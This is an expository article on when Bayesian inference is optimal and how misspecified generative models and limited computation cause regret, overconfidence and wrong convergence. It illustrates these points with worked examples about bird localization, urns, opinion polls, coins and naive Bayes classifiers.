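# Bayesian inference with approximate generative models and limited computation

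## What does it mean for Bayesian inference to be optimal?

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from data to their causes. A reasoner starts with a probability for each possible cause, calculates how probable the data would be under each, and combines the two into revised probabilities. The rule for combining them goes back to Thomas Bayes (1763) and, in something like its present form, to Pierre-Simon Laplace (1774). Statisticians use Bayesian inference to estimate unknown quantities, perception scientists use it to model how people see and hear, and many philosophers treat it as the standard for rational belief. Its reputation for being optimal rests on a short theorem. The theorem assumes a correct model of how the data arise, and using it takes enough computing power to finish the calculation.

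### Locating a bird by eye and ear

*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) describes a hunter who wants to shoot a bird hidden in a tree. A branch shakes, and a chirp comes from roughly the same place. The bird's direction $s$, in degrees from straight ahead, is a latent variable, meaning a state of the world that the observer wants to infer but cannot see directly. The hunter has only two measurements, $x_V$ from the eye and $x_A$ from the ear, each with some random error. The measurements also depend on nuisance variables, such as how loudly the bird sings or how many leaves cover the branch, which are of no interest for the task.

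A generative model is a description, in probabilities, of how hidden causes produce the data. Its prior, $p(s)$, gives the probability of each direction before any measurement. Its likelihood, $p(x_V,x_A\mid s)$, gives the probability of the measurements for each direction the bird might be in. Bayes' rule turns the two into the posterior, the probabilities of the possible directions after the measurements:

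$$p(s\mid x_V,x_A)=\frac{p(x_V,x_A\mid s)\,p(s)}{p(x_V,x_A)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of the measurements, summed over every direction. Dividing by it only makes the posterior sum to one, but in large problems this sum can be impossible to compute. The hunter removes nuisance variables with a similar sum, averaging over all the ways the bird might sing and weighting each by its probability.

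Liu and colleagues distinguish the likelihood from the measurement distribution, although the two usually share a formula. The measurement distribution is an objective fact about the observer's eyes and ears, while the likelihood is what the observer believes about how measurements arise. Modellers generally assume that the two match, but they can differ.

Suppose that each measurement scatters around the true direction in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, with variance $\sigma_V^2$ for the eye and $\sigma_A^2$ for the ear, that the two errors are independent, and that the hunter has no prior reason to favour any direction. The posterior is then proportional to the product of the two likelihoods:

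$$p(s\mid x_V,x_A)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(x_V-s)^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(x_A-s)^2}{2\sigma_A^2}\right)$$

Expanding the squares leaves an exponent that is quadratic in $s$, so the posterior is another Gaussian. Completing the square gives its mean $\hat s$ and its variance $\sigma_{VA}^2$:

$$\hat s=\frac{x_V/\sigma_V^2+x_A/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_A^2},\qquad \sigma_{VA}^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_A^2}$$

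The combined estimate weights each cue in proportion to its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance, and the precisions add up. If vision has a standard deviation of 2° and hearing has one of 4°, their precisions are 0.25 and 0.0625, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the visual estimate of the bird's direction is 10° and the auditory estimate is 5°, the combined estimate is 9°. Its variance is 3.2, lower than the variance of 4 for vision alone. A Gaussian prior acts as a third cue, so a prior centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 10° pulls the estimate in to about 8.7°.

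People give more weight to the more reliable cue. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists experiments that found this for height judged by sight and touch, location by sight and sound, and slant from two visual cues. This is a weaker finding than showing that people use exactly the right weights. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the bird shook the branch. If the wind shook it, the hunter should ignore the branch, but a model that leaves out that possibility still gives a precise answer.

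### The optimality theorem

A posterior assigns probabilities to the possible states, but the hunter must choose one place to shoot. A loss function $L(s,a)$ measures how bad it is to take action $a$ when the true state is $s$, and the best action depends on this function. For example, the best aim is the posterior mean if the loss is the squared error, and the posterior median if it is the absolute error.

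Now take a prior $p(s)$, a likelihood $p(x\mid s)$ and a loss that is never negative. A decision rule $d$ assigns an action to every possible set of data $x$. Its average loss, over causes and data together, is

$$r(d)=\iint L(s,d(x))\,p(x\mid s)\,p(s)\,dx\,ds$$

Suppose that some rule has a finite average loss, and that for every $x$ the rule $d^*$ picks an action with the lowest posterior expected loss. Then the average loss $r$ satisfies $r(d^*)\le r(d)$ for every rule $d$. Evans (2026) proves this in *Theory of Statistical Inference*. Since $p(x\mid s)\,p(s)=p(s\mid x)\,p(x)$, a rule's average loss equals its posterior expected loss averaged over $x$. A rule that minimizes the posterior expected loss at every $x$ therefore minimizes the average loss.

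The chapter *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* gives an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone picks an urn with equal chances and draws one ball, and a guesser who sees its color must name the urn. The guesser loses 10 for naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, and 6 for the opposite mistake. After a blue ball, the posterior probability of urn 1 is one third, so the guesser should name urn 2, which has an average loss of 3.3 compared with 4 for urn 1. The same reasoning gives urn 2 after red and urn 1 after green. The average loss under this rule is 2.1, the lowest any rule can achieve. If the larger penalty were above 12, the best guess after a blue ball would be urn 1, even with the same probabilities.

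The rule is optimal only on average over the two urns. It loses 3 on average when the ball comes from urn 1 and 1.2 when it comes from urn 2. The minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case average loss, always names urn 1 after a green ball and names it with probability 9/22 after a blue one. Its average loss is about 2.18 for either urn, so someone who doubts that the urns are equally likely could sensibly prefer it. Evans regards Bayesian decision theory as the only fully satisfactory approach to decisions, but still calls the choice to average losses somewhat arbitrary.

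The proof also assumes that the joint distribution $p(x\mid s)\,p(s)$ used to compute the posterior is the one that generates the causes and the data. The guarantee covers actual losses only if this is true. If the urns hold different balls than the guesser thinks, the figure of 2.1 applies only to the urns the guesser has in mind.

### Three conditions

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, give three conditions under which the standard posterior is the only desirable belief. First, the prior must be correct, meaning that it encodes exactly the best judgement available before seeing the data, including everything learnt from earlier observations. Second, the likelihood must be correct, meaning that it matches the process that generates the data for some value of the unknown parameter. Third, computation must be unlimited, so that the resources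 needed to compute the posterior don't matter.

A correct prior in this sense is a matter of judgement, but the losses someone actually suffers depend on frequencies. A hunter's prior may perfectly summarise a lifetime's experience, yet the hunter may enter a wood where the birds sit in different places. The theorem still guarantees the hunter the lowest expected loss under that prior, but it guarantees nothing about the actual loss.

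Some Bayesians would relax the condition on the likelihood in the same way, by treating it as a statement of belief. Knoblauch and colleagues reply that this changes little, because a likelihood contains far more probability statements than anyone has the time or introspection to make. The likelihood on paper is therefore at best an approximation to the belief. Taken literally, the conditions on prior and likelihood fail in every real analysis. Traditional statisticians accept this, and check and revise their models until the failures look small. That approach works only as long as small failures do little harm.

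### Optimal in what sense?

People mean different things when they call an observer optimal. Suppose the hunter has one false belief, that the ear is as exact as the eye, with a standard deviation of 2° for both. The hunter then takes the plain average of the two cues and aims at 7.5°. That aim is right given the belief, so the hunter is optimal relative to the hunter's own model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, hypothesize that addiction can be understood in this way, as sound inference from a maladaptive generative model, and illustrate the idea with simulations.

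Relative to the world, the same hunter does badly. The plain average has an error variance of 5, which is 56 per cent higher than the 3.2 achieved with the right weights. The hunter's own posterior has a variance of 2, so the hunter is more confident than a correct reasoner despite being less accurate. Perception researchers who call people optimal usually mean optimal relative to the world, meaning as good as the noise in the senses allows. They compare people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance that the available data permit on a given task.

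Optimality relative to one's own model is a much weaker claim, because so much behaviour satisfies it. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Evans notes that when the number of states is finite, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior. Schwartenbeck and colleagues conclude from theorems of this kind that any behaviour a loss function can describe is Bayes-optimal under some prior beliefs, which goes further than the finite theorem does. But even the finite theorem implies that a prior which makes someone's choices look optimal explains little without separate evidence that the person holds it.

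The usual philosophical standard also concerns the reasoner's own probabilities, which must obey the axioms of probability and change according to Bayes' rule. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) argues that Bayesian models of the mind cannot show that people meet this standard, because the models rely on approximations. One reply is to change the standard to the best that a limited reasoner can do.

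*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives a definition of that kind. No real program can choose the optimal action in a non-trivial environment, because the next observation usually arrives before the calculation ends. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program with the best expected performance in a given set of environments, out of all the programs its machine can run. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) uses a different term, calculative rationality, for the ability to compute the right action eventually, with no limit on time. If the hunter needs a second to combine eye and ear, and birds seldom sit still for a second, the best program may use only the eye's estimate and accept its variance of 4.

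### Measuring how wrong a model is

Statisticians usually define a model as a family of distributions $p(y;\theta)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some value of $\theta$ gives the distribution that generates the data, and misspecified otherwise. Not knowing $\theta$ doesn't make a model misspecified. A gambler who doesn't know a coin's bias, but considers every bias from 0 to 1, has a correctly specified model as long as the tosses are independent and the bias stays constant. If the coin wears down and its bias drifts, the model is misspecified because no single value of $\theta$ describes all the tosses.

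Scientists' models of observers can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues had 15 people locate lights and sounds, over 3,000 trials each, and fitted the standard observer model, which assumes a Gaussian prior and equal sensory noise in every direction. The model fit poorly and could not reproduce the finding that people's answers varied far less straight ahead than towards the sides.

The usual measure of the discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per observation when a distribution $p$ stands in for the true distribution $g$:

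$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)=\sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{p(x)}$$

If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is $0.7\log(0.7/0.5)+0.3\log(0.3/0.5)\approx 0.082$ per toss, using natural logarithms. Over 100 tosses, the expected shortfall in log probability is 8.2, so the true distribution typically makes the data about 3,700 times more probable than the fair-coin model does. Swapping the roles of the two coins gives a divergence of 0.087, so the divergence is not symmetric and is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and infinite when the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

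Now suppose the gambler considers only two biases, 0.4 and 0.5. The model is misspecified because neither is the true bias. Their divergences from the truth are 0.184 and 0.082, so the best-fitting parameter is 0.5, the one with the smaller divergence.

### Wrong model or inexact calculation

An observer can also fall short by calculating badly with a correct model. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, call both failures suboptimal inference but trace them to different sources. In their simplest case, a politician receives two opinion polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. The model is easy to state, and so is the calculation, which weights the polls 0.9 and 0.1. Recognising cars is harder because nobody can write down a complete model of how cars produce images. Someone who has never heard of convertibles lacks part of the model, and would still lack it with more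 time to think.

For smell, the generative model is easy to write because odours in a scene add together, but exact inference is hard to compute. Mammals have about a thousand types of receptor for tens of thousands of odours, and the time exact inference takes grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. More computation helps here because it brings an approximate posterior closer to the exact one. When the model is wrong, more computation brings the reasoner closer to the wrong model's exact posterior.

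The same people can show both failures. In the experiments of *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, subjects estimated the position of a target and received the relevant probabilities explicitly, so they had no prior to learn or remember. They still performed suboptimally. The observer model that best explained their answers combined wrong values for cue reliability, a noisy reading of the prior, a few lapses of attention, and choices that scattered across the posterior instead of always falling on the best target.

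## Why does inference with an approximately correct model fall short?

A reasoner whose model is only roughly right arrives at a posterior that differs from the correct one. The action that looks best under the wrong posterior can't do better on average than the action that is best under the correct one. The size of the loss depends on the decision, and is sometimes zero.

### Regret from a wrong posterior

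Let $P$ be the posterior that the correct model gives for the data at hand, and $Q$ the posterior that the reasoner uses instead. Write $L(P,a)$ for the expected loss of action $a$ under the probabilities in $P$. The action $a_P$ has the lowest expected loss under $P$, and $a_Q$ has the lowest under $Q$. The reasoner takes $a_Q$, and the regret is the extra expected loss that results:

$$R=L(P,a_Q)-L(P,a_P)\ge 0$$

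The regret can't be negative, because $a_P$ minimizes $L(P,a)$ over all available actions and $a_Q is one of them. Dawid and Musio (2014) give this argument in one line in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. The argument holds for every data set, so the average regret over all data can't be negative either. It also holds whether $Q$ is wrong because of a bad model or an inexact calculation.

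A wrong posterior can still do better than the correct one on a single occasion. The hunter who trusts ear and eye equally will hit a bird that sits at the plain average of the two estimates. Over many birds, though, this hunter's regret averages 1.8 in squared error.

The two urns show that a wrong model can cause regret but doesn't always. With the penalties given earlier, urn 2 is the better guess as long as the probability of urn 1 is below 0.375, and after a blue ball it is one third. A guesser who wrongly thinks that urn 1 holds 40 blue balls and 50 green ones, when it holds 20 and 70, considers the urns equally likely after a blue ball and names urn 1, at an expected loss of 4 instead of 3.33. Blue balls make up 30 per cent of draws and the other guesses stay the same, so the average loss rises from 2.1 to 2.3. A guesser who wrongly thinks that urn 1 holds 23 blue balls and 67 green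 ones still makes the best guess every time, so the average loss stays at 2.1.

### Forecasts, where every error costs something

In some tasks the action is to announce a probability distribution. A common way to score such forecasts is the logarithmic loss: a forecaster who announces the distribution $f$ and then sees the outcome $z$ loses $-\log f(z)$. If the outcomes really follow the distribution $g$, the expected excess loss from announcing $f$ is

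$$\mathbb{E}_g[-\log f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_g[-\log g(z)]=\sum_z g(z)\log\frac{g(z)}{f(z)}=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)$$

The excess is exactly the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth, so every error in the forecast costs something.

If the chance of rain is 70 per cent and a forecaster says 50, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a correct forecast. The excess of 0.082 is the same divergence as in the earlier biased-coin example. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), the excess is $(0.7-0.5)^2=0.04$. But a walker who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above a third will take it on either forecast, so the error causes no regret.

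Dawid and Musio show that the walker's problem also defines a way to score forecasts, in which a forecast's score is the loss from the action it leads to. The true probabilities always have the lowest expected score, but many false ones have the same expected score.

### How large can the regret be?

The KL divergence can greatly exaggerate how much a wrong model harms practical decisions. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, point out that the divergence depends heavily on rare events. If a model gives probability zero to something that happens once in a thousand times, the divergence is infinite, even if the model is almost exactly right about everything else.

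For decisions with limited stakes, the total variation distance is more useful. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_s|P(s)-Q(s)|$$

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, switching from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expected loss of any given action by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Applying this twice gives a bound on the regret:

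$$L(P,a_Q)\le L(Q,a_Q)+\mathrm{TV}\le L(Q,a_P)+\mathrm{TV}\le L(P,a_P)+2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

The middle step holds because $a_Q$ is the best action under $Q$. The regret is therefore at most twice the total variation distance. In the rare-event example, the distance can be as small as 0.001, which limits the regret to 0.002 even though the divergence is infinite. For this reason, Jewson and colleagues argue that anyone who wants good decisions should ask for closeness in total variation.

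The bound on regret grows with the worst possible loss. If that loss is a million, a distance of 0.001 allows a regret of up to 2,000, so dam designers have good reason to care about one-in-a-thousand floods.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small regret when losses are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the rain forecast, this bound is 0.203, close to the actual distance of 0.2. The converse is false, because a model with a large divergence can still lead to good decisions.

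How close the regret comes to the bound depends on which side of a threshold the wrong posterior falls. In a choice between two classes where a mistake has a loss of 1 and the right probability of the first class is $\eta$, choosing the less likely class has a regret of $|2\eta-1|$ (Plummer, 2026, *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*). With $\eta=0.7$, a reasoner who puts the probability at 0.49 picks the wrong class and has a regret of 0.4, just under the bound of 0.42. At 0.51, the reasoner picks the right class and has no regret, although the bound still allows 0.38. *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) uses an averaged form of this bound and describes it as loose, which is why choosing the right class is easier than estimating its probability.

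### The politician and the two polls

Beck and colleagues' politician receives one poll of 900 people and one of 100. Suppose that 60 per cent of all voters approve of the politician. The variance of a poll of $n$ people is $0.6\times0.4/n$, so the standard deviations are 1.63 percentage points for the large poll and 4.90 for the small one. With the optimal weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is

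$$\sqrt{0.9^2\times\frac{0.24}{900}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.24}{100}}\approx 1.55\text{ points}$$

This is the same precision as a single poll of 1,000 people. A politician who assumes that the two companies polled equal numbers will take the plain average instead:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2\times\frac{0.24}{900}+0.5^2\times\frac{0.24}{100}}\approx 2.58\text{ points}$$

The plain average is only as precise as a poll of 360 people, so the politician would do better to use the large poll alone.

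Beck and colleagues simulated the polls week after week with approval fixed at 60 per cent, and the plain average varied much more than the optimal estimate. Both estimates use the same pairs of numbers, but the plain average gives the small poll's sampling error five times the weight it should have. Beck and colleagues stress that the extra variation does not come from added noise, though someone who saw only the estimates could easily think the calculation was noisy.

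The politician also misjudges how precise the estimate is. If the politician assumes 500 people in each poll, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.24/1000}$, so the politician reports a standard deviation of 1.55 points when the real one is 2.58. The politician's 95 per cent range therefore contains the true figure only about 76 per cent of the time. Averaging the estimates over many weeks would shrink both the real and the reported error, but the real one would stay two thirds larger.

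Whether the choice of method matters depends on how the politician uses the estimate. If the politician plans to call an election whenever estimated approval is above 50 per cent, both estimates will be above that threshold practically every week. If the threshold is 58 per cent, the optimal estimate falls below it in about 10 per cent of weeks and the plain average in about 22 per cent.

### When a wrong model costs nothing

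The exception is easiest to see in a task with only two answers. An observer has to say whether an item belongs to category A or category B. Items from A give measurements centred at +1 and items from B give measurements centred at −1, both with Gaussian noise. The true standard deviation of the noise is 2, but the observer believes it is 1. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of category A and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the posterior odds in favour of A after a measurement $x$ are

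$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\exp\left(\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With equal priors the first factor is 1, so the odds favour A whenever $x$ is positive, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The observer therefore makes the same choices as someone who knows the true noise, and gets 69.1 per cent of items right, the best possible score. But the observer is overconfident. After a measurement of +1, the observer gives A a probability of 88 per cent, when the correct probability is 62 per cent. The observer's average confidence over all items is also about 88 per cent. The total variation distance between the two posteriors averages 0.19, so the bound on the loss of accuracy is 39 percentage points, although the actual loss is zero.

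False confidence does harm once a decision depends on it. Suppose the observer can pass on an item, and gains 1 for a right answer and loses 3 for a wrong one. Answering then improves the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 75 per cent. An observer who knows the true noise answers when the measurement is more than 2.20 away from zero, and gains about 0.11 per item on average. The overconfident observer answers whenever it is more than 0.55 away, and loses about 0.07 per item on average, which is worse than always passing.

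The error also shows up when the priors are unequal. Suppose that 75 per cent of items belong to A and the observer knows this. The best rule is to answer A unless the measurement is below −2.20, because weak evidence for B shouldn't outweigh a strong prior for A. The observer overestimates the strength of the evidence and answers B whenever the measurement is below −0.55. About a fifth of all measurements fall between these two cut-offs. The observer answers B for all of those items, but about 61 per cent of them are A.

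The observer combines useful evidence with a correct prior by Bayes' rule, but is right only 73.3 per cent of the time. Ignoring the measurements and always answering A would give an accuracy of 75 per cent, and the best rule would give 77.7 per cent. By the observer's own calculation, the accuracy should be 87.3 per cent.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the noise, is less harmful here. An observer who makes it relies too much on the prior, and in the extreme case always answers A, which loses 2.7 points. An observer who underestimates the noise relies too much on the measurements, and in the extreme case ignores the prior, which loses 8.6 points. This is why experimenters need more than one benchmark to judge how well people combine information. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* compares its subjects' scores with the best possible score and with the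 scores of someone who uses only the prior or only the cue.

The same exception applies to real classifiers. The simple Bayesian classifier (naive Bayes) treats an item's attributes as independent once its class is known, which is rarely true. If two attributes are exact copies, the classifier counts the same evidence twice, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The probability is wrong, but the more likely class is still the same. The choice changes only if other evidence favors the other class strongly enough to outweigh this evidence counted once but not twice, as odds of 5 to 1 would.

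Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested the simple Bayesian classifier on 28 data sets. Its average accuracy was 79.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for C4.5, a program that learns decision trees and does not assume independence. The Bayesian classifier was more accurate on 19 of the data sets and less accurate on the other 9.

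The classifier also wasn't reliably worse where its independence assumption was more badly wrong. Domingos and Pazzani measured how strongly pairs of attributes depended on each other within a class. On data about labour negotiations, the average dependence was high, at 0.474, and the classifier beat all three rival programs with an accuracy of 91.3 per cent. On chess endgames, the average dependence was only 0.015, but the classifier scored 88.0 per cent and C4.5 scored 99.2. The measure misses dependences that involve three or more attributes, and these may matter in chess. The rivals also had to learn from limited data, so beating them doesn't prove that the classifier's choices were optimal. Domingos and Pazzani do prove optimality for some problems, such as learning a rule under which an item belongs to a class only if it meets all of several conditions.

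Results like these suggest judging an approximate posterior by the decisions it leads to. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) notes that many approximations can lose no utility, and describes methods that account for expected utility when computing the approximation. Plummer calls an approximation adequate if the action that is best under it has a regret below a chosen tolerance. However, adequacy holds only for one decision. The observer with equal priors, for example, has a posterior that is adequate for naming the category but not for deciding when to pass.

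### Is the inference suboptimal, or only the model?

Beck and colleagues describe the politician's use of a plain average as suboptimal inference. Schwartenbeck and colleagues would call it optimal inference with a suboptimal model, because they judge inference by the agent's own beliefs. They apply this description to a game in which a player can accept a small offer of 9 to 35 pence or wait for a large one of 80 pence. The longer the player waits, the more likely the small offer is to disappear and the less likely the large one is to arrive.

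Schwartenbeck and colleagues found in simulations that players who had little confidence that their plans would succeed accepted the small offer early, and players who underestimated the risk of losing it waited too long. They hypothesize that people with addictions have both tendencies.

The two descriptions agree on all the facts about the politician who believes that each company polled 500 people. The sample sizes were actually 900 and 100, and the politician's false belief leads to the plain average, which has a standard deviation of 2.58 points. Beck and colleagues themselves trace the loss to an incorrect assumption. The dispute here is only about the word "optimal", because Beck and colleagues judge the plain average relative to the world, while Schwartenbeck and colleagues judge it relative to the politician's own model.

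Schwartenbeck and colleagues chose their words for a practical reason. One player might accept the small offer early out of impulsiveness, and another out of an anxious belief that the offer is about to vanish. If both fell equally far short of the best play, a score of how suboptimal they are would not tell them apart. A description of what each player believes would distinguish them, which matters because they might need different treatment.

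They also give reasons why a simplified model can be sensible. A model with fewer details is less likely to fit noise, which may be part of why naive Bayes did so well against more flexible programs. The regret argument is compatible with this, because it compares a wrong posterior with the right one and doesn't imply that someone who lacks the right model should switch to a more complicated wrong one.

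Whether the person really holds the false belief is still a factual question. A second politician might know the sample sizes but take the plain average because it is easier to work out. Both politicians would give the same estimate every week, so we can't tell from their estimates which of them has the wrong model. We could find out by telling both of them the true sample sizes, because the first would switch to weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second would keep using the plain average. Beck and colleagues' term covers both politicians, but "optimal inference with a suboptimal model" describes only the first.

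The claim about addiction needs a similar test. If people with addictions wait too long because they underestimate the risk of losing the offer, they should also underestimate it when they bet on it directly. The simulations show that such beliefs would produce the behaviour, but not that people with addictions hold them. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the researchers estimated each participant's beliefs from their choices and linked changes in participants' confidence to midbrain activity. This is some evidence that the model describes how people play the game, but it doesn't show that addiction leaves inference intact.

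## What does a learner with a wrong model come to believe as data accumulate?

A learner who keeps updating a wrong model will often settle on a firm belief. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter, the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but a gambler considers only 0.4 and 0.5 as the probability of heads. The gambler will become certain that the coin is fair, because 0.5 fits the data better than 0.4.

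### Why the best fit wins

Let $g$ be the distribution that produces the data, $\theta^*$ the best-fitting parameter and $\theta$ any other parameter. After $n$ independent observations, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(\theta\mid y)}{\pi(\theta^*\mid y)}=\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta^*)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{p(y_i;\theta)}{p(y_i;\theta^*)}$$

The prior term stays the same however long the learner watches, while the sum keeps growing. By the law of large numbers, the average of its terms approaches

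$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{p(y;\theta)}{p(y;\theta^*)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta})$$

This is negative because $\theta^*$ has the smaller divergence, so the odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ shrink exponentially. For the gambler, the two divergences differ by about 0.101 per toss. If 70 of 100 tosses land heads, a gambler who started with even odds now favors a bias of 0.5 over 0.4 by about 26,000 to 1. The gambler never considers a bias of 0.7, which would explain the same tosses far better than either.

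With a continuous parameter, the values near the best fit must outweigh infinitely many worse ones combined. We call a parameter bad if its divergence exceeds the minimum, $K^*$, by more than $\varepsilon$. Dividing every likelihood by $g$ doesn't change the posterior. After this division, the bad parameters have a combined weight of at most about $e^{-n(K^*+\varepsilon)}$. The parameters whose divergence is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the minimum have a combined weight of at least about $m\,e^{-n(K^*+\varepsilon/2)}$, where $m$ is their prior probability. The ratio of the first weight to the second is at most about $e^{-n\varepsilon/2}/m$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

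This sketch requires the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the best fit, because otherwise $m$ could be zero. The average log-likelihoods must also converge uniformly over the bad parameters, so that none of them keeps fitting the data unusually well by chance. A closed and bounded range of parameters with a well-behaved likelihood is enough for this. The observations don't have to be independent. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) cites a theorem that gives the same limit for many kinds of dependent data. Data that depend on the learner's own actions need a separate treatment.

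Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart (2012) derived the shape of the posterior as it narrows around the best fit. They assume a fixed number of parameters, a single best fit away from the edge of the parameter range, a log-likelihood that is smooth near it, and a divergence that curves upwards in every direction from it. The prior density must be continuous and positive there, and the posterior must already be narrowing at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which itself approaches the best fit. A wrong model can also make the width of this Gaussian a misleading measure of uncertainty.

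### Error bars that stay wrong

With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95 per cent posterior interval contains the true parameter in about 95 per cent of repeated data sets. Jewson explains that intervals from a misspecified model lose this property, even when the target is the best-fitting parameter.

For a single parameter, let $V$ be the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. Let $J$ be the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log-likelihood at the same point. Then

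$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{sampling variance}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}JV^{-1}$$

The sampling variance describes how much the estimate varies across repetitions of the study. Statisticians call its formula the sandwich because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. The two variances agree if the model is correct, because $J$ then equals $V$. Otherwise they usually differ, and more data doesn't bring their ratio closer to 1, since both shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

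Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a Gaussian and assumes a variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. Here $V=1$ and $J=4$. With a flat prior, the posterior after $n$ observations is centred on the sample mean and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$. The learner's 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations each way, which is only 0.98 standard deviations of the sample mean, so it contains the true mean about 67 per cent of the time. After 100 observations the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 and the sample mean's is 0.2. After 10,000 they are 0.01 and 0.02, and the coverage is still about 67 per cent.

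This learner's best guess converges on the true mean, and only the stated confidence is wrong. A learner can also be underconfident. If it assumes a variance of 4 when the true variance is 1, its 95 per cent intervals contain the mean 99.99 per cent of the time.

Estimating the variance as well fixes the problem in this example, but not in every case. Suppose a learner fits a straight line through the origin and assumes the same unknown noise variance at every point. In reality, half the points lie exactly at the origin, and the other half have $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, with noise of variance $\sigma_0^2$ around a flat line. The learner finds the right line and estimates the noise variance as $\sigma_0^2/2$, which is the correct average over all points. But only the noisy points carry information about the slope, so the real variance of the estimated slope is twice what the learner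 reports, and the 95 per cent intervals contain the true slope about 83 per cent of the time.

### Two wrong coins

When several parameters tie for the best fit, Berk's theorem still guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the set of those parameters, but the posterior need not settle on one of them.

Take a fair coin and a learner who allows only biases of 0.25 and 0.75. Both have a divergence of 0.144 from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so with even prior odds

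$$\log\frac{\pi(0.75\mid y)}{\pi(0.25\mid y)}=(\text{heads}-\text{tails})\,\log 3$$

The log odds are a random walk with steps of $\log 3$, so the learner usually becomes confident in one of the two biases, even though the evidence is balanced in the long run. After 100 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 8, which gives odds of $3^8$, or 6,561 to 1. The learner gives one of the biases a probability of at least 98.8 per cent in about 76 per cent of such experiments, and ends with even odds in only 8 per cent.

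The learner may then come to favour the opposite bias. There is a 19 per cent chance that it favours one bias after 100 tosses and the other after 200. A random walk of this kind returns to its starting point infinitely often, so the learner will keep returning to even odds. The chance of at least one return between toss 100 and toss 10,000 is about 94 per cent. The waits between returns tend to get longer, though, and during most of them the learner is very confident in a false conclusion.

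Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a similar learner who considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8. If the real bias is 0.6, the learner eventually comes to favour 0.8, which is the better fit, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 10 per cent chance that the learner doesn't favour it. If the real bias were 0.8, that chance would be below 1 in 10,000. So a wrong model can slow learning even when it has a unique best fit. They also mention the biologist Ziheng Yang's conjecture that an effect like the one with the two coins explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

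### Outliers and tails

Even when the posterior settles on one parameter value, that value may not be the one the learner wants. It minimizes the average logarithmic loss, and the loss on an observation grows without limit as its probability under the model approaches zero. A few observations that are nearly impossible under the model can therefore outweigh all the others.

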